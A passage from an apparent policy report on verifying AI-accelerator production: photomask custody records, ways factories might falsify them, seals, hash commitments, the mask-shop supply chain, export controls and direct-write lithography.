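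Imaging would be the slower part. At the speed used for the 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about 3.6 years to cover the bottom layer of an 850-square-millimetre die. Smaller cells need finer pixels, and halving the pixel width would quadruple the number of pixels, raising the time to more than 14 years. A hundred microscopes could image the layer at that finer resolution in about two months. A state might accept that once for a new design, but not as a routine check.

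Photographing only the governance feature would be far quicker. At the 28 nm speed, 0.01 square millimetres takes about 22 minutes, or an hour and a half with pixels half as wide, plus the time to prepare the chip. This would be a reasonable routine test of the feature's own transistors, but not of the circuits elsewhere on the die that the feature is supposed to control.

These estimates assume that the method would still work on a 7 nm chip, which no published experiment has tested. The results down to 28 nm give some grounds for optimism. Matching a layout to a picture cell by cell worked in all four generations and found every added cell, even when the change was a single cell. The later analysis ran on a laptop. Electron microscopes resolve details of a few nanometres, so they can image the structures on a 7 nm chip. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a laboratory would notice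 if an entire governance feature were missing at 7 nm, 5 nm or below.

The same results do not justify any particular detection rate for small changes, because the researchers tested only one chip per generation and image quality varied along with circuit size. Steffen Becker, who worked on both studies, told the trade fair COMPAMED that the image quality of individual logic components deteriorates as the technology shrinks. Transistors also changed from flat structures to upright fins after 28 nm, so the images would look different. Dorschel and colleagues expect smaller processes to have more cells that resemble each other, but they base this mainly on a single 28 nm library. The three misses do not show that small changes are undetectable at 7 nm, since better software later found all three.

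A convincing experiment would repeat the blind test on a 7 nm or 5 nm chip, with some changes in the wiring layers and some in a circuit that resembles a governance feature. The chip's designer would have to supply the layout, and the foundry would probably have to agree.

If the governance feature were a separate chip, like the guarantee processor that Aarne and Petrie propose, its designers could avoid most of these problems by choosing an older process. At 40 nm, a square millimetre holds nearly 900,000 cells, more than enough for a simple processor, and the first study imaged an area of that size in about two days. A laboratory could therefore photograph every cell in a sample of finished chips, though the chip would still be harder to check than a 6502. Inspectors would have to take the sample before assembly or break open the tamper-resistant enclosures.

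## Custody and records of masks inside a chip factory

A laboratory can photograph only a sample of the chips a factory makes, but the factory keeps records of every wafer. It also tracks its masks, because one dirty or misplaced mask can spoil thousands of wafers before anyone notices. An inspector could use these records to work out which masks printed which chips. To hide a second mask set, a factory would have to falsify the records, which gets harder as more separate records must agree.

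### The life of one mask

The records begin with the order. *Specification of Data Structures for Photomask Orders* (2012), a standard from the chip industry trade association SEMI, defines a file format in which a chipmaker's software can place an order and the mask shop's software can return measurements of the finished plates. Companies may still use the standard, but SEMI now classes it as inactive, so a verifier could not count on finding every order in the same form.

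Each plate can carry a small, machine-readable square code, similar to a QR code. SEMI's *Specification for Marking of Hard Surface Reticle Substrates* (2002) sets the code's shape and its position near the edge of a 6-inch plate. SEMI's *Specification for Use of Data Matrix Symbology for Automated Identification* (2005) does the same for EUV masks. Neither standard sets the format of the information in the code, so an agreement would need its own numbering system. Mask shops also use internal numbers. For example, Toppan's plant in Texas gave one to every mask, according to Caffrey's *Site Security Target Toppan Lite* (2017).

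The mask travels in a pod, a closed carrier that keeps dust out. SEMI's *Specification for a Reticle SMIF Pod (RSP)* (2004) describes the ordinary pod. SEMI's *Mechanical Specification of EUV Pod for 150 mm EUVL Reticles* (2014) covers the double pod used for EUV masks, which has a protective inner case.

The Chinese foundry Hua Hong has published a description of security at two factories in Wuxi that make chips for smart cards and similar products (Fei, 2025, *Site Security Target of Hua Hong Semiconductor Limited*). Staff count incoming items, check them against the shipping list, and enter each one in a tracking system under a unique number. A factory may also inspect the mask pattern on arrival to confirm that it matches the mask shop's last inspection and to find damage from transport. *Best-practice evaluation-methods for wafer-fab photomask-requalification inspection tools* (2014)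 includes this step.

The mask then goes into a stocker, an automated storage cabinet, until the factory needs it for a lot of wafers, usually 25. A program called the manufacturing execution system determines where each lot goes next and which mask it needs. An automated vehicle or a person then takes the mask to the scanner.

SEMI's *Specification for Reticle and Pod Management (RPMS)* (2017) sets out how scanners, inspection machines and stockers should handle masks. The machine reads and verifies the identities of the pod and the mask, then reports the mask's movements and use to the factory's central computer. It also reports when a pod door opens and when the factory assigns a mask to a lot, according to *Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard*, a guide by the software vendor PDF Solutions. The guide describes the standard as a requirement for machines that handle masks in factories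 using 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for advanced chips. Another SEMI standard, P42, covers the mask data that a scanner needs to load its settings automatically. The equipment therefore already produces many of the records that a verifier would want.

The factory has to keep masks clean between jobs. According to Toppan's *Repell, Reclean, & Recycling*, a factory may recheck a mask after a certain number of wafers, after a certain time, or when someone suspects damage. The mask sometimes leaves the factory for this work. When Toppan replaces a damaged pellicle, it plans the mask's return down to the flight number. It also compares the mask with measurements taken when it was new, which might reveal a later alteration.

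Cleaning gradually wears away a mask's pattern. Chen estimates in *Mask Contamination* that an EUV mask prints about 20,000 wafers between cleanings and lasts for about ten cleanings. A mask in constant use would reach 20,000 wafers in two weeks, so the factory would replace it about twice a year. Masks for older, optical scanners last about five times as long. Entegris, which sells a system for keeping masks free of haze, reported that the memory-chip maker Inotera sometimes had to buy duplicate mask sets because of cleaning and wear. A factory may therefore have an innocent reason for owning even a whole extra set.

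Hua Hong keeps scrapped masks in a secure place and destroys them under the supervision of qualified employees, who document the destruction. Other factories sell their old masks. Toppan buys used plates, strips them and turns them into new mask blanks, and has processed more than a million. An old mask that is sold can therefore become the blank for an undeclared mask, which a verifier who counted only newly made blanks would miss.

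### Who could falsify the records

Each step leaves a record that somebody controls:

| Record | What it should contain | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Mask order | Layers and number of copies | The customer and the mask shop, acting together |
| Delivery inspection | Plates received and their condition | The factory, for example by leaving out a plate |
| Storage log | When each pod enters and leaves | Whoever runs the storage software |
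| Scanner job | Mask, lot and number of wafers | Factory engineers or the scanner's manufacturer |
| Manufacturing execution system | Every step for every lot | The factory's software staff |
| Cleaning count | Cleanings so far and wafers since the last one | The factory or an outside cleaning firm |
| Scrap certificate | Plate, date and witnesses | The people who sign it |

A single dishonest employee could probably alter one of these records but would struggle to alter all of them. Hua Hong's rules are meant to stop this kind of attacker. The company counts sensitive items in and out so that none goes missing, a practice Fei calls "zero balance". Each handover requires either an automated check or the agreement of two employees. ANSSI (2025), the French cybersecurity agency, certified the two factories after a French laboratory evaluated them at Hua Hong's request. A Chinese chipmaker has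 therefore accepted a foreign assessment of how it handles masks, presumably because the certificate helps it sell chips.

The same rules offer little protection against the factory's owner, who employs both people at the handover. Fei lists thieves, hackers, bribed staff and honest mistakes as threats, but doesn't mention a dishonest operator.

The records may also be worse in practice than the standards suggest. Adam (2025) writes in *Reticle Management* that many factories underinvest in tracking their masks and remain vulnerable to mix-ups. Adam works for camLine, which sells tracking software and so has an interest in this claim. A verifier should still expect some honest errors and would need to know how common they are before treating a discrepancy as evidence of cheating.

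### Making the counts agree

Even an owner who controls every record has to keep the records consistent with one another. A lot cannot pass through a layer without a scanner job, and the storage log must show that the mask was out of the stocker at the time. The number of cleanings should roughly follow from the number of wafers printed. The plates on hand should equal those received minus those scrapped or sent away. If a factory received 172 plates for one design, scrapped 10 and sent none away, an inspector should be able to find the other 162.

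The most useful comparison is between the number of wafers printed and the number of times each mask was used. Suppose a factory makes only one product, an approved accelerator die with 80 masks, and prints 10,000 wafers a month. Each wafer goes through a scanner once for every mask, for a total of 800,000 passes a month. With 60 dies per wafer and one die per exposure, each layer needs 600,000 exposures. If the factory has two copies of mask 31 and used copy A for 6,000 wafers and copy B for the other 4,000, the logs should show 360,000 exposures with copy A and 240,000 with copy B.

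Now suppose that the factory cheats on 1,000 wafers. It might print them in addition to the declared 10,000, using a complete second mask set and leaving them out of its records. Or it might print 1,000 of the declared wafers with an altered version of mask 31:

| Monthly count | Honest month | Complete second set | Altered mask 31 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wafers in the manufacturing execution system | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
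| Passes counted at the scanners | 800,000 | 880,000 | 800,000 |
| Logged uses of registered masks | 800,000 | 800,000 | 799,000 |
| Unexplained passes | 0 | 80,000 | 1,000 |

The complete set produces a gap of 1,000 passes on every layer, while the altered mask produces that gap on only one, so the inspector would know which layer to examine.

A careful cheat could hide either discrepancy by putting a copy of the registered mask's code on the altered mask. The scanner would then log the missing 1,000 uses under the registered mask's name, and all the totals would agree. The inspector's best chance would be to find records that put the registered mask in two places at once, such as a camera showing it in the stocker while a scanner reported using it. Otherwise someone would have to examine the plates or the chips.

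In a factory with many products, the operator could log the 1,000 extra wafers as phone chips and log false uses of the phone chip's masks to match. The scanner totals would agree with the records, but 1,000 of the recorded phone chip wafers would not exist. To notice that they were missing, the verifier would have to track the phone chip wafers out of the factory and through testing and packaging.

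Legitimate repeat exposures also make the totals less exact. When a layer prints badly, the factory can often strip off the light-sensitive coating and expose the wafer again. If this happened on 1% of passes, it would add 8,000 passes a month, enough to hide 100 undeclared wafers, or 6,000 dies. In a factory that printed 100,000 wafers a month with similar numbers of masks, the same 1% could hide 1,000 wafers, or 60,000 dies. However, the factory would have to claim false repeats on all 80 layers, and real ones probably cluster on the difficult layers. Comparing the totals layer by layer would therefore work better than comparing a single sum.

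A verifier could roughly check the factory's claimed number of wafer mask layers against the power company's meter readings. TSMC's *2024 Sustainability Report* measures energy efficiency in wafer mask layers per kilowatt-hour, so the company already counts its output in much the same unit as the passes in this example. A factory's energy use also depends on its other machines and its air conditioning, so this check might reveal a large amount of hidden production but would miss a gap of 1%.

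Cleaning records would be of limited help. By Chen's figures, an undeclared EUV mask could print 20,000 wafers, or 1.2 million of these dies, before its first cleaning, and 12 million dies over ten cleanings. One undeclared set could therefore supply a very large run without regular replacements that might attract attention.

Wear might reveal a partial replacement if the factory used it to print extra wafers. Printing those wafers would also use the registered masks for the other 79 layers, which would then need cleaning sooner than expected from the logs. Chen cites a study by the memory-chip maker Micron in which even one cleaning changed the pattern on some EUV masks, so an inspector might detect unrecorded cleanings by measuring the masks. Nobody appears to have tested this as a way of checking a factory's records.

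### Sealing masks that are in use

Nuclear inspectors use seals so they don't have to watch everything all the time. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts tamper-evident seals, each with its own identifier, on containers of nuclear material, and inspectors examine them on visits, as Wasil and colleagues describe. If a seal is intact, the inspector can conclude that nobody has opened the container since the last visit, without measuring the contents again.

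Seals work for material that can stay in its container for months, but a working mask comes out every day. The example factory prints each layer on 400 lots a month. If the scanner printed four lots each time it loaded a mask, the 80 masks would leave their pods about 270 times a day in total. Inspectors could not replace that many seals by hand, and a broken seal would not indicate tampering because normal use would break the seal on every mask.

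Masks also differ from nuclear material in that a factory can have them copied from a file. Sealing a registered mask therefore does not stop the factory from ordering another plate with the same pattern or a different one, whereas a seal on plutonium controls a scarce material.

Seals would still suit masks that are not in use, such as spare copies, masks for discontinued products, and masks on their way to or from a mask shop or cleaning firm. Inspectors could seal the pod before the journey and check the seal on arrival. Without a seal, a mask sent out for a new pellicle could come back altered or be swapped for a different plate.

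For masks in daily use, the verifier could seal the area around them instead. All accelerator masks would be kept in one stocker with a single entrance, where the verifier's camera and code reader would record every pod. An electronic seal on each pod could log when it was opened, and inspectors could compare those times with the scanner jobs. Any opening between jobs would need an explanation. Scanners also have an internal library where masks can wait between jobs, so the verifier would need a reader there too, or a rule that the masks return to the stocker.

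A scanner lock that rejects unregistered masks would need little new equipment, because under the SEMI standard the scanner already reads the mask's identity and checks it with the factory's computer. The main change would be that the operator could no longer decide which identities to accept.

Finally, the verifier could witness the scrapping of masks. Hua Hong's supervised destruction is a reasonable starting point, with an inspector replacing one of the employees. A factory could put a copied code on a worthless plate and keep the original, so the inspector would have to confirm the plate's identity by comparing its flaws with those in the register. The factory would then have to break up the plate or, if it wanted to sell it, strip it under supervision and have it added to the count of mask blanks. Mask shops would need the same procedure for their rejects.

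### Committing to records before anyone disputes them

A factory might keep honest records for years and then change them when an inspector asks a difficult question. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, proposes a cheap way to make such changes detectable. The proposal covers finished chips and is meant to expose smugglers and secret data centres.

Factories can burn an identifier into every die during testing, usually by blowing tiny fuses. It typically gives the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. Cankaya infers that TSMC has an archive of these identifiers or something similar, although TSMC has not published one. An employee working with smugglers might delete entries from it to hide which chips had gone missing. Insiders are a concern at TSMC. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current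 and former employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of its 2 nm process.

Cankaya's solution is a Merkle tree. TSMC would compute a hash of each record, then combine and hash the results in pairs until only one hash, the root hash, was left. It would publish the root hash whenever it added a batch of chips, but keep the records secret. If anyone later changed a record, the recomputed root hash would no longer match the published one. The public logs of website certificates that web browsers rely on use the same method.

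The method would suit mask records at least as well. The example factory completes 400 lots a month on 80 layers, or 32,000 scanner jobs. Each record could list the lot, the mask, the scanner, the time and the number of wafers. If an inspector asks which mask printed layer 31 of a particular lot, the factory hands over that record and 15 hashes (about 480 bytes) from the tree. The inspector can then recompute the root hash and confirm that the record has not changed since the factory published the root. The other 31,999 records stay secret if the factory added a random number to each before hashing it.

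Chip and mask records would be more useful together. An inspector in a data centre could read a chip's identifier through the test pins on its circuit board, without opening the package. The inspector could then look up the chip's lot and the 80 masks that supposedly printed that lot. If the identifier were missing from the archive, or if the lot had no scanner jobs, the chip's origin would need explaining. A factory could give an undeclared chip the identifier of a declared one, but an inspector who found both chips would notice the duplicate.

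A root hash does not show that the records were true or complete when the factory entered them. For existing chips, Cankaya answers that a false archive would have required secret production before governments had much reason to want it, and without any whistleblowers. This argument is fairly strong when applied to TSMC's past production, and it favours committing to existing mask records now, while they are less likely to be part of a dispute. It is weaker for SMIC, which has worked under American export controls for years and may already have reasons to hide some of its output. It would not apply to masks made after an agreement, because everyone would know that inspectors would read the records.

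### When the operator controls the computers

The hardest problem is that the factory's owner controls the machines that write the records. Wasil and colleagues list "doctoring logs" as a way to evade inspections of data centres, and a chip factory could do the same. The scanners report to the factory's computer, which its programmers could set to omit certain jobs or change the names of masks. The root hash would not reveal this, because it only shows whether records were changed after they were hashed.

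Frequent commitments would make the records harder to falsify. If the factory had to publish a root hash every hour, it could not wait for inspectors' questions before inventing its answers. It would have to make all the false records agree within the hour, while handling about 1,100 passes. A bribed employee could hardly manage that, but a state could automate it. Against a state, the commitments would therefore be useful mainly when combined with measurements that the factory does not control.

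Simple devices could take those measurements. A sensor belonging to the verifier could count the wafers entering each scanner, and a reader could record the code on each mask as it went in. Each device would sit in a tamper-evident case, sign its readings and send them directly to the verifier. In the example, the wafer counters alone would reveal the 80,000 unexplained passes, without disclosing anything about the design. Because the factory might try to cover a sensor or load wafers another way, the verifier could add a separate power meter of the kind Baker suggests for chip-making machines.

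Sensors would not detect an altered mask with a copied code, so inspectors would also have to examine some of the plates in use. They could stop scanners at random moments, remove the mask and compare it with the register. In the month with the complete second set, about 9% of passes would use undeclared plates, so 30 checks would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. If the factory had printed only 100 undeclared wafers, 30 checks would have a 26% chance, and about 300 would be needed for a 95% chance. A large factory with many products would need more checks for the same number of undeclared wafers, unless inspectors could tell which scanners were printing accelerators.

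A factory could swap a mask within minutes, so these checks would have to come without warning, and occasional visits would not be enough. The New START nuclear treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues, while the earlier START I treaty provided for continuous monitoring at certain sites. A factory that prints accelerators would need monitoring closer to that of START I, with inspectors who live nearby and can enter the scanner area at any hour.

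## Who makes masks and who supplies the mask makers

Inspectors would trust a chip factory's mask records more if they could check them against records kept by someone else. A factory that doesn't make its own masks buys them from another company. Even a chipmaker with its own mask shop normally buys its blank plates, and the machines that write and inspect the masks, from other companies. Those suppliers know what they delivered. The main ones are in Japan, the United States and Europe.

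### Captive and merchant shops

A captive mask shop belongs to a chipmaker and mostly supplies its owner's factories, while a merchant shop sells to any customer. According to the annual report of the Chinese merchant shop Longtu Photomask (2026), Intel, Samsung, TSMC and SMIC make most of their advanced masks in-house.

SEMI (2019) reported that captive shops had 64% of the mask market in 2018, down from 65% the year before. This appears to be the latest public figure. Photronics says work has recently been moving towards merchants but gives no percentage. Captive shops probably make a larger share of the most advanced masks than of all masks.

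The largest merchant mask maker is Tekscend Photomask, which was called Toppan Photomask until 2024. Envalith's company profile cites a SEMI study that put Tekscend's share of merchant sales at 37.8%. Tekscend has plants in nine locations across North America, Europe and Asia. Photronics has eleven plants, including three in Taiwan and two in China. It runs a joint venture in Xiamen, China, with Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), a large Japanese merchant.

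The most detailed public account of China's mask industry is Longtu Photomask's *关于深圳市龙图光罩股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票申请文件的审核问询函的回复* (2026), a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange about a planned share issue. Longtu wants money for a new production line, so it has a reason to emphasise how much China depends on foreign masks. But it describes its competitors in specific terms and draws on their annual reports.

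| Mask shop | Type | Finest process served |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Captive | About 2 nm |
| SMIC | Captive | Probably 7 nm and below |
| Tekscend | Merchant | EUV masks, with 2 nm under development |
| Photronics | Merchant | Below 28 nm, with research on 7 nm and EUV |
| DNP | Merchant | 28 nm or finer |
| Luxin (part-owned by Newway) | Chinese merchant | 90 nm, with 40 nm samples on the way to customers |
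| Guanshi | Chinese merchant | 55 nm |
| Longtu | Chinese merchant | 90 nm, with 65 nm samples at customers |
| Jingrui (part-owned by the foundry Nexchip) | Chinese merchant | None yet; 28 nm planned from 2027 |

Tekscend, Photronics and DNP dominate merchant sales of 28 to 40 nm masks in China, according to Longtu. No Chinese merchant sells them in volume yet.

### Who makes the masks for SMIC and Huawei

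No public document identifies the shop that makes the masks for SMIC's 7 nm chips or for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. SMIC most likely makes them itself. Longtu writes that Chinese merchant mask makers cannot make masks for processes below 28 nm and that only "a very few" leading chip factories in the country can. It does not name those factories, but its annual report lists SMIC among the companies that make most of their advanced masks in-house. Foreign merchant mask makers have the skill, but American export rules could stop them from supplying SMIC.

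Other Chinese factories may now need such masks. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Huawei was building a line in Shenzhen for 7 nm phone and Ascend chips, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025). Reuters has since reported that Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has started 7 nm production with Huawei's involvement. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* calls it plausible that Hua Hong uses SMIC's process. If so, SMIC's mask shop might also make Hua Hong's masks, or the two companies and Huawei might share a shop that nobody has described. Hua Hong is one of Longtu's customers, but Longtu's masks are far too coarse for the critical layers of a 7 nm chip.

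Merchant masks might be good enough for the less critical layers. Longtu explains that the masks in a set differ widely in quality, because only a few key layers need the finest process and customers save money on the rest. SMIC could therefore make the critical masks for an accelerator and buy the coarser ones from merchants. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it does. Such purchases would matter to a verifier, because even 20 masks from an outside shop would leave a record that someone had ordered a set.

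The Chinese merchants may also be less far behind than the process labels suggest. SMIC prints its 7 nm chips with the same type of DUV scanner that other factories use for 28 nm. The scanner's optics limit how close together the lines on a mask can usefully be, and SMIC gets finer patterns by multi-patterning. A mask for 7 nm therefore need not have much finer lines than a mask for 28 nm, although the lines must be placed very accurately so that the patterns from several masks line up. A merchant that masters 28 nm may be a few improvements away from making critical masks for an accelerator. Jingrui plans to make 38,400 masks a year and Longtu 15,000 on its new line, so an agreement signed in the late 2020s should cover these shops from the start.

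### When the chipmaker owns the mask shop

Buying masks from a merchant leaves records at two companies. The chipmaker sends an order and a design file, and the merchant sends back plates and an invoice. A courier carries the plates, and customs officers may record them if they cross a border. The chipmaker would need the merchant's help to hide the purchase.

A captive shop can skip all of this because one management controls the order, the mask writer, the inspection and the delivery, and can leave a mask out of the records at every step. If the shop is on the same site as the factory, an employee can carry the mask to the factory without leaving the site. Inspectors at the gates, whom Baker's plan relies on to monitor the factory, would see only blanks going in and chips coming out. A captive shop also writes test masks for the chipmaker's engineers, so it has a good excuse for having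 masks that belong to no product.

The parties could make up for some of this by treating the mask shop as a separate declared site. Every mask moving between the shop and the factory would have to go through one hatch, where the verifier's equipment would read its code and photograph it. This would not be expensive, but the chipmaker would have to let the verifier close off other routes between the buildings.

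According to Photronics, most captive shops maintain business and technical ties with merchants, and a few sell masks to outside customers. Those dealings leave records with the merchants and customers, but probably not of the masks an inspector most wants to know about.

A merchant mask maker is not necessarily independent of the state either. Longtu keeps production, quality and delivery information on every mask it has made, so that it can trace the cause of a customer's problem. These records would be very useful to an inspector, but the Chinese government could order the company to make an undeclared set and leave it out of the records. Foreign ownership gives only limited protection, since Photronics warns its investors that China might expropriate its plants there. Until then, its American managers would probably notice a large order missing from the accounts, and the company could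 keep copies of its Chinese order records abroad.

### How many masks, and how long each takes to write

The eBeam Initiative has published the best counts of the world's masks. In its 2019 survey, eleven companies reported 599,536 masks, including 2,789 EUV masks, according to Semiconductor Engineering. In 2020, ten companies reported 558,834 masks for the year to June. These appear to be the latest counts, and the totals depend on which companies answered.

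An undeclared set of 80 masks would be about 1/7,000 of the masks in the 2020 survey, too few to notice in industry totals, so the verifier would have to count masks at each shop. EUV masks were an exception in that survey, because so few were made that an extra 15 or 20 would have been a noticeable fraction of one shop's output. There must be many more EUV masks today, and SMIC has no scanner that could use them.

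Writing a mask takes much longer than printing with one. In the 2020 survey, multi-beam writers, which draw with many electron beams at once, took an average of 12.14 hours per mask. The year before, the older single-beam writers averaged 8.64 hours. Many masks take less time, and Longtu gives a range from tens of minutes to more than ten hours.

A shop would use a multi-beam writer only for the difficult layers. If an 80-mask set had 20 of those and each mask took 12.14 hours, one writer would finish them in about ten days, compared with 40 days for the whole set. Longtu expects a laser writer to produce 800 masks a month, so one could write the other 60 masks in just over two days. A shop could therefore write a second mask set in under two weeks, using less than 3% of one multi-beam writer's year. Inspection, repair and cleaning would take additional time. In the 2019 survey, masks for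 processes from 7 nm up to 11 nm took 11 days on average from order to delivery.

Inspectors who visited every three months could miss the whole job. They could ask for the mask writer's job log, but it might falsely show the machine as idle for those ten days, which would be plausible because idle time is common. Longtu's new plant in Zhuhai used its writers for 6,077 of 18,469 available hours in 2025 because it was still building up its business. To rule out hidden work, a verifier would need an independent measurement, such as the machine's power use or the running hours of its electron source.

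### Blanks, writers and inspection machines

A few companies supply nearly everything that an advanced mask shop needs. The suppliers in this table are mostly those that Longtu lists for its own production:

| Item | Main suppliers | Possible Chinese substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mask blanks | Hoya and Shin-Etsu (Japan) | Chuanxin, Shaoguang |
| Pellicles | Shin-Etsu and Mitsui (Japan) | None named |
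| Electron-beam writers | NuFlare and JEOL (Japan), IMS (Austria) | 48th Research Institute of the state-owned company CETC |
| Developing and etching machines | SUSS MicroTec (Germany), Applied Materials (US) | Ruize, Leuven Instruments |
| Defect inspection machines | KLA (US), Lasertec (Japan) | Yuwei, Weipu |

Photronics also relies on a limited number of suppliers and buys its blanks mainly from Japan and South Korea. Even fewer companies supply multi-beam mask writers. Tekscend Photomask worked with IMS, which makes the machines, to install Europe's first one in Dresden in 2024. Demand for multi-beam writers should grow as masks use more curved shapes, which single-beam writers draw slowly. In the eBeam Initiative's 2025 survey of experts, 77% of respondents expected leading mask shops to be able to make at least some masks with curved shapes in volume by the end of 2026, according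 to Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market*.

Two Chinese suppliers, Chuanxin and Shaoguang, already sell Longtu blanks for coarser masks. Three others, Ruize, Yuwei and Weipu, have supplied some of the equipment in the Zhuhai plant. Longtu describes CETC's institute only as a potential source of electron-beam writers. Longtu thinks Chinese suppliers could replace foreign ones in an emergency, but only after a long period of joint development. It is unknown whether SMIC's own mask shop uses any Chinese blanks or machines for its 7 nm masks.

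Longtu's planned line suggests what a secret mask shop would require. The line would cost 1.95 billion yuan (roughly $280 million) and occupy about 8,100 square metres of an existing building. It would need 32 main machines, including four writers and six defect inspection machines, and the inspection machines cost more than the writers. An electron-beam writer takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and more than two years to be ready for production. A chip factory then normally spends another 18 to 24 months testing masks from a new supplier at this level.

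A government could easily afford a mask shop of this size, and the building would not stand out in satellite pictures. It could also save money by making far fewer than 15,000 masks a year and accepting more defects. The mask writers would be the hardest equipment to obtain discreetly, because so few companies make them. Building a shop from nothing would take about four years at the normal commercial pace, so a state that wanted a second mask set soon would probably use a shop it already had.

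Blanks are easier to hide. A set of 80 masks would take about 0.5% of the blanks that Longtu's new line would use in a year, before allowing for rejects. A verifier who compared blanks delivered with masks made would detect the set only if the count were almost exact. A shop could claim that it had broken 80 plates, so the verifier would have to inspect the broken plates. The shop could also strip old masks to reuse the plates, or buy extra blanks before an agreement took effect. The light-sensitive coating on a stored blank deteriorates, but shops such as Longtu's can coat plates themselves.

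### What export controls cover

Several countries already restrict trade in mask technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, lists blanks for EUV masks, the more precise electron-beam mask writers, and machines that write directly on wafers. Each member decides for itself whether to grant an export licence. In 2023 Japan added EUV pellicles and machines for inspecting EUV masks to its own export control list.

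American rules apply most widely. Photronics explains that they can cover a mask if it was made in the United States or with American technology, or if it contains more than a small amount of controlled American content. They could therefore prohibit Photronics's foreign plants from making or delivering masks for restricted customers. The United States added Huawei to its list of restricted entities in 2019 and SMIC in 2020.

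The controls are looser for older processes. Longtu says that trade restrictions mainly target products for advanced chips and that its foreign suppliers can still deliver what it needs for 28 to 40 nm, though it warns investors that this could change. The distinction between older and advanced processes is awkward for a verifier, because a mask writer that a merchant mask maker bought for 28 nm masks might also be able to make some of the masks for a 7 nm accelerator.

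Export licences could help verification if governments required suppliers to report each delivery and later confirm where the machines are. However, export restrictions encourage Chinese mask shops to buy blanks and machines from domestic suppliers. Each time a shop replaces a Japanese supplier with a Chinese one, the verifier loses a record that the Chinese government does not control. Countries that want to track Chinese masks might do better to keep selling blanks and counting them.

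### Which records to trust

For a Chinese factory with a captive mask shop, the available records would rank roughly as follows, from most to least independent of the inspected state:

| Rank | Record | Who holds it | What it could reveal | Main gap |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blank deliveries | Hoya, Shin-Etsu | Number and grade of plates | Chinese, stripped or stockpiled blanks |
| 2 | Machine sales and service visits | NuFlare, JEOL, KLA | Which machines exist, where they are, perhaps their running hours | Chinese machines, and any the maker no longer services |
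| 3 | Orders and deliveries at foreign merchants | Photronics, Tekscend, DNP | Masks by customer and layer | Masks from captive shops |
| 4 | Orders, job logs and inspection reports at Chinese merchants | Longtu and others | The same, with the pattern of each mask | The state can order omissions |
| 5 | Orders, writer job logs and inspection reports at the captive shop | The chipmaker | Every plate and its pattern | The factory's owner writes them |

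The most independent records contain the least detail. Hoya knows how many blanks it shipped, but not what patterns were written on them. The captive shop's inspection reports would include images of the masks, but the factory's owner could delete those reports.

The makers of the machines could help close this gap. A mask writer could keep a running count of its exposures and sign it with a key that only the manufacturer held, and a service engineer could read the count during routine maintenance. No supplier is known to offer this. Suppliers would need permission from their customers and their governments, and a Chinese shop might respond by servicing its own machines. If service visits to a declared shop suddenly stopped, inspectors would at least have a reason to ask questions.

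The ranking also depends on which state the inspectors are checking. If China wanted assurance about TSMC or Intel, its officials might give little weight to Japanese delivery records, because Japan is an ally of the United States. They would probably insist on their own sensors or on inspectors from a neutral country.

### Larger masks from the 2030s

The equipment to watch will change if the industry adopts larger masks. In September 2026, TSMC and ASML started an initiative to move EUV lithography from 6-inch to 12-inch masks (ASML, 2026). They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and to use the masks in production by 2033. Samsung has joined the initiative, according to a separate ASML announcement (2026). In a third announcement, ASML (2026) says that the larger masks measure 6 by 12 inches and that Intel has worked on the format for more than three years.

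Larger masks would make up for the small exposure field of High-NA scanners, as The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks* explains. But existing mask equipment is built around 6-inch plates. Mask shops would need new blanks, writers and inspection machines, and factories would need new pods and storage. ASML and Intel say they are working on the change with mask makers, automation suppliers, design software companies and materials providers. The change would give a verifier a rare chance to register a class of machines before anyone owns one. If the parties acted before 2031, suppliers could report each new writer and inspection machine on delivery, and no earlier ones would be sitting unrecorded in storage.

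The new format will also require new standards for the codes on masks and the pods that carry them. Governments could ask SEMI to include a common numbering system and signed records of each use in these standards, which would be much cheaper than changing thousands of existing machines. Masks would also take longer to write. At the average speed in the 2020 survey, a multi-beam writer would need about 24 hours for a pattern of twice the area, although faster machines will probably be available by then.

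None of this would stop chipmakers from using 6-inch masks. High-NA scanners already work with them, and Intel uses these scanners in production for some layers. TSMC plans to start using High-NA scanners in 2030, also with 6-inch masks. Older EUV scanners can print a full-size accelerator die from a 6-inch mask and will stay in use for years. SMIC's DUV scanners would not be affected. An agreement made before the 2030s would have to rely on tracking today's equipment, and later agreements would still have to account for it.

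### Writing chips without masks

A factory could avoid mask controls by drawing patterns directly on the wafer with an electron beam. Photronics warns investors that new ways of transferring designs to wafers could reduce or eliminate the need for masks. Direct writing is still a remote prospect for mass production, as the long writing times for masks show.

A scanner copies a mask's pattern about 60 times onto each wafer, so a direct writer would have to draw it about 60 times. If each die took 12.14 hours, as a mask does, one layer on one wafer would take 30 days. That estimate may be too high, because the pattern covers only a sixteenth as much area on the wafer as on the mask. At the same speed per square millimetre as on a mask, the layer would take about 45 hours, but the finer detail would probably slow the machine down. A scanner can print 20,000 wafers in two weeks.

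One direct writer would take between 5 and 83 years to write a single layer of an undeclared run of 1,000 wafers, and an advanced chip has dozens of layers. A state would need hundreds or thousands of direct writers to finish the run within a year. Machines designed for wafers may be several times faster than these estimates, but a state would still need many of them.

A factory could more easily use an electron beam to make a small change to an otherwise normal chip. It could print every layer with approved masks and use the beam to add one short line to each die, perhaps connecting the governance feature's output to a fixed voltage. The machine would have to draw only 60 tiny shapes per wafer. If loading, aligning and writing took ten minutes per wafer, one machine could alter 1,000 wafers in a week. The factory would need a light-sensitive coating that also responds to electrons, and would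 have to align each line to within a few nanometres, but both are normal requirements for direct writing.

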